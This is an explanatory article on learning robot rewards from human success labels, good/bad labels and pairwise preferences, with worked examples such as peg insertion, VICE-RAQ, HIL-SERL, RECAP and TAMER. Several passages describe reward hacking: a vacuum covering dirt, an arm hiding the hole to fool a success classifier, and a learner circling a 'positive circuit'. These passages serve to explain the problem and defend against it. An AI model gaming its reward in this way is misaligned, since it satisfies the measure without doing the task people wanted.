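# Binary labels and pairwise preferences as sources of reward for robots

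## Two questions a person can answer about a robot's behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. In a board game, the rules determine who wins, and the result supplies the reward. A robot arm on an assembly line has no such rules, so someone has to define good work in numbers. An engineer can write the numbers directly, or show people what the robot did, ask them about it, and work out the numbers from their answers. The engineer can ask whether a piece of behaviour is good, or which of two pieces is better. Both questions are simple enough to ask many hundreds of times.

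Fitting a peg into a hole shows why a person's judgement is useful, because seeing whether the peg is in is easier than writing a formula that rewards a robot arm for getting it there. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained an arm to do this task with a 3D-printed peg that had about 2 millimetres of clearance. In *Variable Compliance Control for Robotic Peg-in-Hole Assembly*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) wrote a reward formula by hand, as a weighted sum of two terms. The first grows as the contact force approaches a desired insertion force. The second gives 100 points for a completed insertion and up to 100 more for finishing early, and deducts 50 for a collision, which also ends the attempt. "Completed" means within 1 millimetre of the true goal position, and "collision" means a force above a set maximum. The designers therefore had to choose two weights, two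 forces, a distance and three point values, and the task itself does not determine whether the penalty for a collision should be half the reward for an insertion.

A reward formula that works for one part may also fail on the next. The experiments in *Learning Dense Rewards for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (2020) included a simpler handmade reward based only on the distance between the gripper and its target. It worked satisfactorily with a peg but much worse with a USB plug, which has a tighter fit and must be held at the right angle. A reward for success alone needs no such design, but with it the robot never succeeded at either task within the training budget. Engineers therefore add intermediate rewards that guide the robot towards the goal, a practice known as reward shaping. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) warns that shaping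 can become arbitrarily difficult as tasks grow more complex. The robot may also collect the reward without doing the job. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera finds no dirt, and that may cover the dirt up instead of removing it.

### The loop that both questions share

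At each time step the robot is in a state and takes an action. The state is everything about the arm, the peg and the board that affects what happens next. In Johannsmeier and Narang's set-up, the robot acts ten times a second, and each action is a small change in the gripper's position and orientation. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose actions. It rarely has access to the whole state. Johannsmeier and Narang's policy uses two wrist-camera images and the gripper's pose and velocity.

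A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. In their peg task, it lasts at most 150 steps, or 15 seconds. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory, often one or two seconds long. The return is the sum of rewards over a segment or trajectory. With discounting, it is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. They set γ to 0.97, so a reward five seconds away counts for about a fifth as much as an immediate one, and taking longer to reach a reward lowers the return.

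The last term is the reward model, a function fitted to human answers that gives each state or action a number for the robot to maximise. It replaces the handwritten formula and, once fitted, can score behaviour that nobody has looked at.

Training then goes round in a loop. Wirth and colleagues describe it for comparisons, and it serves equally well for labels:

1. The robot acts under its current policy and stores what happened.
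2. The system selects some of that behaviour and shows it to a person, who answers. One such request is a query.
3. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model until its numbers agree as well as they can with the answers so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect more of the reward that the model assigns, and the robot goes back to acting.

The repetition matters because people can only judge what they have been shown. An untrained arm spends most of its time nowhere near the hole, and answers about that behaviour are of little help once the peg is touching the rim. As the policy improves, the queries move to where the difficulty is. Systems can also be choosy about what they ask. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, interrupt training at fixed intervals and pick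 the pairs of segments whose answers should do most to reduce the reward model's uncertainty. (In their experiments a simulated teacher answers, which leaves open how a tired human would do.)

Some systems collect feedback only once. Johannsmeier and Narang collect all their labels before training starts, fit the reward model, and freeze it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, also work from stored behaviour and answers. They object to repeated querying because it requires users to stay involved in training and may expose them, or the hardware, to unsafe behaviour while the robot is still exploring.

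### The two answers side by side, and the phrase "binary feedback"

Suppose the arm makes two attempts. In the first, it scrapes the peg across the board and then gets it in. In the second, it lines the peg up gently but stops just short of the hole. A person who is asked whether each attempt succeeded says yes to the first and no to the second. The same person might say no to both if asked whether each was good. If asked which was better, she has to weigh a scratched board against an unfinished job, and could reasonably choose either attempt.

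When two attempts both fail, they get the same success label, but a person comparing them can still prefer the one that came closer to succeeding. The comparison doesn't record that both failed.

Researchers call both kinds of answer "binary feedback", which can confuse anyone who reads several papers. Metcalf and colleagues use the phrase for comparisons between two segments. Kim and colleagues use it for judgements of one segment at a time as good or bad, and call the results "preference labels" although the person makes no comparison. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses "binary success labels" in its introduction and, a page later, "binary human feedback" to mean comparisons.

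Each question has two possible answers, so an answer gives at most one bit of information, and less when it is easy to guess. If nine attempts in ten fail, labelling a randomly chosen attempt as a success or failure gives just under half a bit on average. The limit is higher when the interface offers more answers. Metcalf and colleagues also let people answer that neither segment is preferable, and a choice among three answers can give up to about 1.6 bits.

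A binary label is a yes-or-no judgement of one item. A success label is a binary label that records whether a state or episode achieved the task, while a good/bad label is one that records whether an action or segment was good, regardless of whether the robot finished the task. A pairwise preference, or comparison, is a judgement of which of two segments or trajectories is better.

### What a label can attach to

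"Is this good?" leaves open what "this" is, and the choice changes both the person's job and what the reward model receives.

The smallest item a person can label is a single action, such as lowering the peg at a particular moment, which they mark as right or wrong. This label is precise, but the person needs some idea of what the action will lead to. Metcalf and colleagues cite people's difficulty in judging one action in one state.

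A label can instead apply to a state. In Johannsmeier and Narang's procedure, an operator steers the arm through short runs and holds down a button whenever the task counts as achieved. Every camera frame recorded during the press becomes a positive example, and every other frame becomes a negative one. This gave them about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives for each task without the operator having to judge each frame separately. The operator's main job was to include states that look like success but fall short of it, such as a peg only partway in.

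Kim and colleagues apply their good/bad labels to 50-step segments from simulated walking and running robots. A segment is long enough to show how a robot moves, which a single frame cannot show.

The largest unit a person can judge is a whole episode. SOAR is a collection of attempts by real robots, each marked as a success or a failure. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) turned these marks into comparisons by pairing one success with one failure and treating the success as the preferred attempt. Many of the tasks had too few attempts or far more failures than successes, which left only three for the test.

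A label on a longer stretch of behaviour reveals less about any one moment in it. A "no" on a 150-step episode could be due to a bad approach, a slip at the rim, or a clumsy last second. The reward model has to estimate how much each step contributed to the label, a problem known as credit assignment.

Comparisons, like labels, can cover items of different sizes. People can compare actions, states or trajectories, and Wirth and colleagues point out that the first two are formally comparisons of very short trajectories. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Event2Reward* that success labels and preferences between whole attempts describe overall quality, and so can miss real progress in a failed attempt or a dropped part and recovery in a successful one. They had annotators mark such events within single attempts, so that the moment after a drop ranks below the moment before it. In a controlled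 test on four simulated tasks, adding these rankings to a reward model helped the robot learn more than adding preferences between whole attempts did. On three real insertion tasks, their full system reached 60.0% success after half an hour of training, 36.7 percentage points above a reward for success alone, though it also benefited from pretraining on some 20,000 hours of video and demonstrations. Since the rankings are themselves comparisons between two moments of one attempt, these results count against judging large items much more than against comparing. Likewise, when labels on states and preferences between long clips give different results, the difference may come from the size of the items rather than the form of the question.

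### Other kinds of feedback

Labels and comparisons are two of many kinds of feedback a person can give a robot. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and sorted human feedback along nine dimensions. Labels and comparisons are alike on most of them. Both evaluate behaviour, whereas demonstrations and physical corrections instruct and stated rules describe. Both are also deliberate, unlike a glance or a grimace, and both ask the person to choose between two answers about behaviour they have watched. They differ in what Metz and colleagues call target relation. A label is absolute because it concerns one item on its own, while a comparison is relative. A separate dimension covers how much behaviour the answer refers to, from a single state or action up to the robot's behaviour in general. Working systems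 often combine several kinds of feedback. Johannsmeier and Narang's arm inserted its peg in all 100 test runs after training on a yes-or-no reward, but it also had 20 demonstrations to start from and an operator who took over when it went wrong.

In TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, a trainer signals approval or disapproval of what the learner has just done. By the early 2010s, several research groups were developing algorithms that learned from comparisons. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used choices between short segments of behaviour to fit neural-network reward models, and much of the later work in robotics follows this method.

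### Points in dispute

The first disagreement is about what the answers determine. A label places an item above or below a threshold, the level of quality above which a person calls behaviour good, while a comparison puts two items in order. Many different reward functions could produce the same answers, and it matters whether they would all train the robot to do the same thing. The SOAR experiment shows that success labels can be converted into comparisons. Whether the conversion loses anything and whether a robot gains from having both labels and comparisons are separate questions.

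Metcalf and colleagues follow the usual assumption that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward. But someone watching the arm might instead be judging how sensibly it moved given where it started, or how likely it now looks to succeed. Using binary labels requires a different assumption, that a person's threshold for a positive label stays the same while the robot improves.

Researchers also disagree about which question people answer more reliably. Kim and colleagues favour good/bad labels because users can provide them with little effort. Wirth and colleagues call preferences between trajectories "arguably the least demanding" type of preference for the person. Torne and colleagues doubt that a single overall preference is easy to give when one attempt is faster and the other safer, so they ask for a separate comparison on each quality. Their objection seems to apply to an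 overall "good" or "bad" label too.

Torne and colleagues object that success labels leave the learning algorithm too much to discover on long tasks, and Metcalf and colleagues that successful examples are hard to obtain when a task has many steps. Comparisons don't require successes, but a person must watch two clips for each one, whereas a person can label a whole run of frames in a few seconds with Johannsmeier and Narang's button. The number of queries is therefore a poor guide to the hours of human work they require.

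## Labels of success: a classifier as the reward

In many manipulation tasks, a person standing next to the robot can see whether an attempt succeeded. She can see whether a computer's memory module sits straight and fully down in its slot, whether a book is on the shelf, or whether a cable is in its clip. The operator often has to look anyway, since someone must put the parts back for the next attempt, and she can label the attempt without watching a second video for comparison. This matters most early in training, when the robot fails at nearly everything. Failures are still easy to label at this stage, whereas comparisons are hard to give because every attempt may be equally bad, as Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*.

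A success label also trains the robot on the criterion its owner will apply later. A factory, for example, judges an assembly robot by how often it finishes the job and how many jobs it finishes in an hour. One label can also cover several ways of finishing. Singh and colleagues had an arm push a book into a shelf with more than one empty slot. They used images of successful placements in different slots, whereas a single photograph of the goal would have tied the robot to one slot. The trained arm usually chose the nearest slot.

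### From labelled images to a number

A person could in principle label every state the robot passes through, but a training run on a real robot produces tens of thousands of them. Engineers therefore train a classifier, a neural network that takes a camera image and outputs a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image shows success. The procedure has three steps:

1. An operator labels camera frames as successes (y = 1) or failures (y = 0).
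2. A fitting procedure adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], averaged over the images. For a true success, an output of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an output of 0.1 costs 2.3, so confident mistakes weigh most.
3. During reinforcement learning, the network scores each new image, and a simple rule turns the score into a reward.

Johannsmeier and Narang give the robot a reward of 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. They train a separate classifier for each of their four tasks, because an inserted peg looks different from a seated memory module. Each classifier adds a few new layers to an image network already trained on a large photo collection, so 100 optimisation steps are enough to fit it.

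Singh and colleagues instead use log p as the reward. It is 0 when the classifier is certain of success and becomes more negative as p falls. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the reward, as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, so the robot can gain by getting closer even when it is far from succeeding. This only helps if p changes gradually. Neural networks tend to jump from "failure" to "success" over a tiny change in the image, so Singh and colleagues also trained their classifier with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Mixup helped on two of their three simulated tasks and slightly hurt on the third.

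With a cut-off, the robot gets no reward for coming close to the goal, but small errors in p far from the goal do no harm, because values of 0.02 and 0.2 both give zero reward. With log p, the robot can increase its reward by moving wherever p rises, even if that leads somewhere useless.

### How a policy exploits a classifier

Training constrains the classifier only on the images someone collected, so its output on other images could be almost anything. Suppose the operator recorded only pegs in the hole and pegs well clear of it. In a wrist camera's image, a peg held in front of the hole at an angle that hides the gap may look much like an inserted one. If the classifier gives that image 0.95, the robot gets the full reward for holding the peg there.

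A rare mistake like this would hardly matter in ordinary image sorting, but it matters in reinforcement learning because training moves the policy towards whatever earns reward. A robot that stumbles on a false success once will return to it, and may end up spending every episode there. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on a test set collected beforehand does little to reveal the problem, since the test set contains few of the states that the policy later learns to reach.

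Singh and colleagues trained robots with a fixed classifier as the reward on three real tasks, and the robots failed all ten test trials on each task. The robots may have exploited the classifier's errors, but some of the failures could also have come from a reward that gave them too little information to learn from. On a simulated door-opening task, training with the fixed classifier failed in nearly every run, but so did training with a reward of 1 for true success and 0 otherwise, which has no errors to exploit.

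### The robot's own states as negatives

When a classifier fails because its training set lacks the states the policy seeks out, an obvious remedy is to add them. VICE, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this without further human labelling. The user supplies images of success. As the robot practises, the system adds the states the robot visits to the training set as failures and keeps refitting the classifier. If the robot repeatedly hides the hole with the peg, the system adds images of this to the failures, and the reward for it disappears.

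The method is sound as long as the robot is failing. Once it begins to succeed, some of the states labelled as failures are actually successes. Suppose that half of each training batch consists of the user's success images and half of the robot's own states, and let q be the share of the robot's states that are successes and look just like the user's images. For every success image labelled 1, the batch then contains q success images labelled 0, so the classifier's best output for a success image is 1/(1 + q). This is 1 when the robot never succeeds, 0.91 when a tenth of its states are successes, and 0.5 when all of them are.

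True failures still score near 0, so they still rank below successes, and the reward doesn't push the robot away from behavior that works. A fixed cut-off works less well because, at 0.85 for example, the robot would stop receiving any reward once more than about 18% of its states were successes.

In the bookshelf example, suppose the user's images are split evenly between two slots, and half of the robot's states are successes, all in the nearer slot. The classifier's best output is then 0.5 for the near slot and 1 for the far one. The reward is higher for the far slot only because the robot hasn't been using it.

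The form of VICE's classifier, exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), is a partial answer. Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and f is a learned function that the system then uses as the reward. According to Fu and colleagues' theory, f equals the log-probability of success once training converges, but the robot has to learn from f long before then.

### VICE-RAQ: asking for a few more labels

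The original VICE needed thousands of success examples and millions of steps of practice, which is too much for most real robots. Singh and colleagues switched to a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old experience, and added queries to the user. At fixed intervals, the user sees an image of the state with the highest estimated chance of success since the last query, and labels whether it is a success. They call the combination VICE-RAQ, where RAQ stands for reinforcement learning with active queries.

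Singh and colleagues asked about the highest-scoring state, which is unusual. A common approach in active learning is to ask about the items the classifier is least sure of, but they found that this worked poorly. They wanted to catch false successes, which can only occur where the score is high.

In VICE-RAQ, answering "no" to a query changes nothing, because the state is already among the negatives. A "yes" adds the image to the success set, though the image also stays among the negatives. With 80 success images and 6,000 stored states, the new image comes up about 75 times as often among the positives as among the negatives if the system draws equally from both sets. Queries therefore counteract the mislabelling just described, specifically for the kinds of success this robot achieves.

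The real-world tests used a seven-jointed arm whose only input was a small colour image, without readings of its joint positions. For each task, the user supplied 80 images of successful outcomes and no demonstrations. The percentages are success rates over ten trials.

| | Pushing a mug onto a coaster | Draping a cloth over a box | Placing a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 25 | 50 | 75 |
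| Practice time | about 1.5 hours | about 4 hours | about 3 hours |
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Queries alone (RAQ) | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Robot's states as negatives (VICE) | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Both (VICE-RAQ) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The queries cover fewer than one in 200 of the states the robot visited. Neither remedy was reliable alone, and which did better depended on the task. Ten trials are enough to tell 0% from 100%, but they are little evidence of whether a second training run would end the same way. In simulation, Singh and colleagues repeated each run five times, and both RAQ and VICE succeeded in some runs and failed in others. VICE-RAQ was much more consistent by the end of training, which makes the bottom row of the table more believable.

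The draping task also shows why the reward had to come from images. Singh and colleagues tried a handwritten reward based on the gripper's distance from its final position. The gripper went straight to that position, and the cloth did not end up over the box.

### Current practice: a frozen classifier and an operator nearby

Johannsmeier and Narang never add the robot's own states to their classifier's training set, yet their robots succeeded in at least 98% of test runs on all four tasks. They took their reward method from HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues built for learning directly on real robot arms (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). HIL-SERL typically needs about 200 positive and 1,000 negative images per task, which an operator collects in around five minutes by performing the task about ten times by remote control.

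Luo and colleagues report accuracies between 95% and 99% for these classifiers. These figures are less impressive than they look, because with five failures for every success, a classifier that always answered "failure" would score 83%. The robot also passed through about 32,000 states while learning to insert a memory module. If the classifier mistook just one failing state in a hundred for a success, the robot would receive about 300 false rewards.

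In practice, people deal with this by hand. When a classifier gave false positives or false negatives, Luo and colleagues recorded more examples of those cases and added them with the correct labels. Johannsmeier and Narang try to anticipate the errors by including negative examples of parts that are only partway in, modules that sit crookedly, and contact with the wrong slot. The idea is the same as VICE's, except that a person decides which states are failures, so real successes don't end up among the negatives.

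The frozen classifier probably also keeps working because the robot explores little. In Johannsmeier and Narang's tasks, the arm starts each episode already holding the part, within 2 centimetres of a fixed position in each horizontal direction. Half of every training batch comes from demonstrations and the operator's corrections. Singh and colleagues' robots had no such human guidance. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most, but together they suggest that a fixed classifier is safe only if something else keeps the robot in situations similar to those in the classifier's training images.

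HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task Luo and colleagues tried, including assembling a shelf and threading a belt over pulleys. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the belt took 6. Imitation learning with a similar amount of human help averaged 49.7%. When Johannsmeier and Narang ran HIL-SERL as a baseline, it averaged 88% on memory insertion over five training runs and reached 85% in a single run on another assembly task. The method works, but perfect scores seem to depend on the laboratory's hardware and tuning.

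For one task, Luo and colleagues had a person supply the reward instead of a classifier. A robot learned to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, and the person recorded the outcome after every attempt. Each attempt lasted two seconds and the robot practised for 10,000 steps, so training required about 500 labels, few enough for a person to provide.

### One classifier for many tasks

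Five minutes per task isn't much for a factory that assembles the same board all year, but it adds up for a household robot with hundreds of chores. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues tried to avoid fitting a new classifier for each task in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023). They started with Flamingo, a large model that takes images and text and produces text, and trained it further to answer questions such as whether the robot had successfully inserted a medium gear. Because the question names the task, one model can serve many tasks.

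To create the training data, people watched recorded episodes and marked the moment of success. Du and colleagues cut each episode into short clips and labeled a clip "yes" if it ended in success. For the robot tasks, they counted an episode as successful only if the model answered "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the last. This rule excluded episodes in which a gear was in place from the start, or in which the robot inserted it and then pulled it out again.

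Du and colleagues did not expect the general model to beat a purpose-built detector under familiar conditions. Its advantage appeared when conditions changed, with new wording in the simulated household or new camera angles and distracting objects in the robot experiments. Both kinds of change are common outside a laboratory. The approach still needed many labels, with more than 546,000 annotated episodes for the household model alone, and they trained a separate version for each of their three settings. A fixed classifier can also pass a test of agreement with people on recorded episodes and still fail as a reward.

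### Labelling whole episodes: RECAP

Labelling a whole episode avoids the need to recognise success in individual frames, but it makes credit assignment harder. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes robots trained with such labels to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The training method, RECAP, starts from one success label per episode. A shirt-folding attempt may last 200 seconds, and the arms receive 50 commands a second, so one label covers up to 10,000 actions.

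RECAP first turns the label into a reward for every step. The reward is −1 for each step before the last. For the last step, it is 0 if the episode succeeded and a large negative number if it failed. The return from any point in a successful episode is therefore minus the number of steps remaining, and in a failed episode it is far lower.

The system then trains a value function, a network that predicts this return from the current image and instruction. A single label doesn't show where an episode went wrong, but many labels together can. If the robot usually fails after dropping the coffee holder, the predicted return falls when it drops the holder.

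RECAP uses these predictions to compute the advantage of each action, which is how much better it turned out than what the policy would do on average. Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 steps to go, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The robot has got 100 steps closer to finishing in only 50 steps, so the advantage is +50. If the prediction had risen to 1,100, the advantage would have been −150. RECAP marks an action as positive if its advantage exceeds a cut-off for the task and negative otherwise, then trains the policy to reproduce all the recorded actions with the mark as an extra input. When the robot is deployed, the system sets the mark to positive.

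A person or a fixed rule still has to judge every episode, but the reward comes directly from that judgement, not from a success classifier. The value function can be wrong, but its errors should be harder to exploit because the policy learns from actions that robots or people took and does not search freely for images that the value function overrates.

Amin and colleagues ran the clearest test of what the labels can do by changing the definition of success. Their starting policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, so they counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. They collected 600 attempts in each of two rounds and gave no corrections or new demonstrations. The resulting policy succeeded 97% of the time. On the harder laundry and espresso tasks, practice that also included human corrections more than doubled the number of successful jobs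 per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The 1,200 labels would not teach an untrained model to fold a shirt, but this model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

### What a success reward leaves out

A robot rewarded only for success has nothing to learn from until it succeeds. When Luo and colleagues removed all demonstrations and corrections from HIL-SERL, its success rate fell to 0% on all three tasks they tested. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot flipped an object in a pan every time, inserted a memory module in 48% of trials, and never managed to fit a car dashboard panel. The full system, which included corrections, started from only 20 to 30 demonstrations and succeeded every time on all three. Reports of robots that learn from a few minutes of labelling therefore leave out much of the human contribution, because the robot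 also relies on demonstrations and corrections to learn how to reach the success that the labels identify.

The reward also doesn't depend on how the robot does the job. An arm that scrapes the board on its way to the slot gets the same reward as one that doesn't. Speed still matters because discounting makes a later reward worth less. Luo and colleagues' robot fitted a solid-state drive in 3.3 seconds on average, against 6.7 for a robot trained by imitation. With their discount factor of 0.97 and ten steps a second, a reward after 3.3 seconds is worth 0.37 at the start of the episode, and one after 6.7 seconds is worth 0.13. RECAP gets a similar effect by penalizing each step.

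Designers handle aspects of behaviour other than success separately. Luo and colleagues subtract a small amount from the reward for each gripper action, so that the robot doesn't keep opening and closing its hand. Johannsmeier and Narang limit velocity, acceleration and jerk in the controller that carries out the policy's commands. The penalty reintroduces a little handwritten reward, and the limits have to come from someone who knows in advance what rough handling looks like.

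People can also define success to include how the robot does the task, as Amin and colleagues did with the collar. This works for one or two requirements that are easy to check. With each added requirement, fewer early attempts get a "yes", so the robot has less to learn from. The robot also can't tell from a "no" which requirement it missed.

### Success as a visible fact

All of these methods assume that success is a fact about the world that a person can see and would judge the same way each time, regardless of their standards, mood or memory of earlier attempts. Mathematically, there is a fixed set of successful states or episodes, and the label records whether a given state or episode belongs to it.

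This is close to the truth for a memory module in its slot. It is less true of a draped cloth, which Singh and colleagues required to lie without wrinkles, because someone has to decide how small a crease may be. Du and colleagues' annotators sometimes disagreed about whether an episode had succeeded, and the majority vote decided. In Amin and colleagues' evaluations, raters scored each episode on several measures of quality, and the researchers merged the scores into one success label. That label is a yes or a no, but it is already close to a good/bad label, which records whether the episode was good.

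A classifier also needs camera images that show whether the task succeeded. An operator can lean over to check whether a connector is fully in, but the network has only its images. More labels won't help if those images don't show what the operator based her answer on. Luo and colleagues chose the views for each task, using wrist cameras for the memory module and a side camera for a USB plug.

The definition of success must also stay the same while the labels are in use. Under the stricter laundry rule, a neat fold with the collar facing down changes from a success to a failure. Any older label that marks such a fold as a success is then wrong, and someone has to rewatch the episode to correct it.

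## Labels of good and bad behaviour

A good/bad label can cover behaviour during an attempt that a success label leaves out. A person can mark a scrape across the board as bad even if the peg then goes in. She can also mark a careful approach as good when the peg never goes in, which gives the robot something to learn from before its first success. She doesn't need to be able to do the task herself. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that some robots have too many moving parts for anyone to steer through a simple interface, but people can still tell whether they are doing well. A label is also easier to give than advice, because people can often see that something went wrong without knowing why.

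White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that labels can also show whether a clip is good or bad in absolute terms, which comparisons can't. A person comparing two poor clips can say which is better, but not that both are bad. Letting her declare a tie doesn't help, because a tie between two good clips looks the same as a tie between two bad ones. A system that learns only from comparisons therefore can't tell how close the robot has come to what the person wants. A person who labels clips one at a time can also give a generous "good" to a clip that shows something rare and useful, such as the peg touching the rim for the first time, to encourage the robot to do it again.

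The argument is weaker when someone chooses the pairs carefully. If one clip in a pair is already known to be good, a preference for the other is evidence that it is good too. White and colleagues accept this for some tasks, but a system that picks pairs automatically may not have a good clip to include.

### TAMER: approval while the robot moves

Knox and Stone's method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), gives the trainer one key for approval and another for disapproval. Her presses train a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the signal she would give for action a in state s. Training happens while the learner acts:

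1. The learner compares the predictions for all the actions it could take and chooses the action with the highest one.
2. If the trainer presses a key, the system estimates which recent actions she meant.
3. The system adjusts Ĥ so that its predictions for those actions move towards her signal.

When the trainer presses nothing, the system doesn't update Ĥ, because she may be distracted or already satisfied. The learner usually doesn't need to act randomly to discover new actions. If she keeps disapproving of one action, the prediction for it falls below the prediction for another, and the learner tries that one. This fails when the trainer doesn't know the value of the best action.

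The second step accounts for people's reaction time. In Mountain Car, one of Knox and Stone's test tasks, a simulated car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to judge each action. Knox and Stone assumed that a key press referred to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. Each action's share of the credit is the probability that the trainer was judging that action. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, and the three before it get 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375.

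Nineteen people trained the car and nine trained a Tetris player, and at least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program. By the third game, the Tetris players cleared about 66 lines on average, while the other learning methods compared had reached at most 5. After thousands of games, though, the best of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most of the Tetris trainers had stopped pressing keys by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the player further.

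These early models were weighted sums of features chosen by the designers, which suit raw images poorly. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced them with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. For each pair of an action a and a signal h, the loss is w(Ĥ(s, a) − h)², where Ĥ(s, a) is the network's prediction of the signal for that action in state s, and w is the probability that the trainer meant that action. The method allowed for delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds between an action and the signal. Since the game ran at about 20 steps a second, each signal covered about 76 steps, each with a weight of about 0.013.

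A trainer can't supply enough key presses to train a large network from scratch, so Warnell and colleagues first trained part of it, without human help, to compress the game images from 51,200 numbers to 100. They also stored every signal and reused it, training the network on stored signals every 10 steps, while people pressed a key about once every 25 steps.

Nine trainers had 15 minutes each and gave roughly 1,000 signals per session. The trained players' average score passed the trainers' own after 7 minutes, and six of the nine trainers ended up with a player better than themselves. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images in the same time. Bowling probably suits the method because a throw involves only a few decisions (where to stand, when to release the ball, and whether to spin it), and a trainer can easily judge each one.

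In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal applied TAMER to a physical robot called Nexi. Nexi could turn left or right, drive forward or stay still, and it chose between these actions based on its distance and angle to an object that the trainer moved. Knox taught it five behaviours with the same algorithm, including stopping at a conversational distance from the object and turning away from it. Teaching Nexi to go to the object took 27 minutes of active training.

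Nearly all the failed sessions failed because the trainer misunderstood what the robot was doing or sensing. When the object left the range of the tracking cameras, Nexi kept acting as if the object were still in its last known position. The trainer judged Nexi's actions by the object's actual position, which Nexi couldn't detect, so even careful labels taught it the wrong thing. An alarm that sounded when tracking was lost solved this problem. All of these results come from one expert trainer, who had the advantage of knowing how the algorithm worked.

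### Why TAMER looks only one step ahead

Always taking the action with the highest predicted signal amounts to reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0, so the robot ignores any approval the trainer might give later. This wouldn't work with a success reward, which is zero until the end of the task. Knox and colleagues argue that it is reasonable with human approval because the trainer has already looked ahead. For example, she approves of the arm moving sideways into line with the hole because she knows this will help with the insertion. Her signal already includes that later benefit, so the robot doesn't need to add it again.

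The way people use the buttons is another reason. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that trainers lean towards positive signals, which can trap a far-sighted learner in what they call a "positive circuit". Suppose a trainer gives +1 when the peg moves into line with the hole, +1 when it approaches, and −1 when it backs away to its starting point. Each trip round this loop earns a total of +1. The robot can repeat the loop indefinitely, whereas inserting the peg ends the episode and any further reward, so a far-sighted robot would keep circling. A short-sighted robot that reaches the hole would insert the peg, because that earns +1 and backing away earns −1.

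Other designers had already moved in this direction. Most earlier systems that learned from human signals used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, while ordinary reinforcement learning rarely goes below 0.9. (COACH, a related method, takes the signal to be an advantage instead, as Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, explain.)

If the learner is short-sighted, the trainer has to teach it the right action for every situation. She can't just approve of the finished job and let the robot work out how to get there. Knox and Stone got a far-sighted learner to work by turning tasks with a fixed end into continuing ones, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off future approval. But the far-sighted learner had trouble again when it updated its estimates mainly for states close to its current one, as a robot with many possible states may have to.

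### A logistic model of one label

TAMER needs its trainer present while the robot moves. People can label recorded segments whenever it suits them, but then one label covers many actions. PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering), Kim and colleagues' method, handles this by averaging. The reward model assigns a number r̂ to each step of a segment, and the average determines the chance that a person will call the segment good:

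R̂ = (r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂_T) / T

P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R̂))

An average reward of 0 is the threshold between "good" and "bad" and gives a 50% chance of "good", while 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. Fitting minimises the same cross-entropy loss as for a success classifier, except that the label constrains only the average reward, not the reward of any single step.

Suppose the model gives a 50-step segment an 88% chance of being good, but the person labels it bad. The loss then pushes down the reward of all 50 steps equally, even if only the last 10 were clumsy. Other labels can correct this if steps similar to the first 40 also appear in segments that people label good.

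### PREC: grouping people who judge alike

People may label the same segment differently because they care about different things. One person using a robotic exoskeleton may want a steady gait, and another may want to save energy. Training a separate policy for every user takes more labels than most users will give, and the manufacturer may have to validate each policy before releasing it. In the United States, medical exoskeletons need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A single policy for everyone avoids these problems but may not suit people with unusual preferences. Kim and colleagues compromise by letting the manufacturer choose a small number of groups and training one policy for each.

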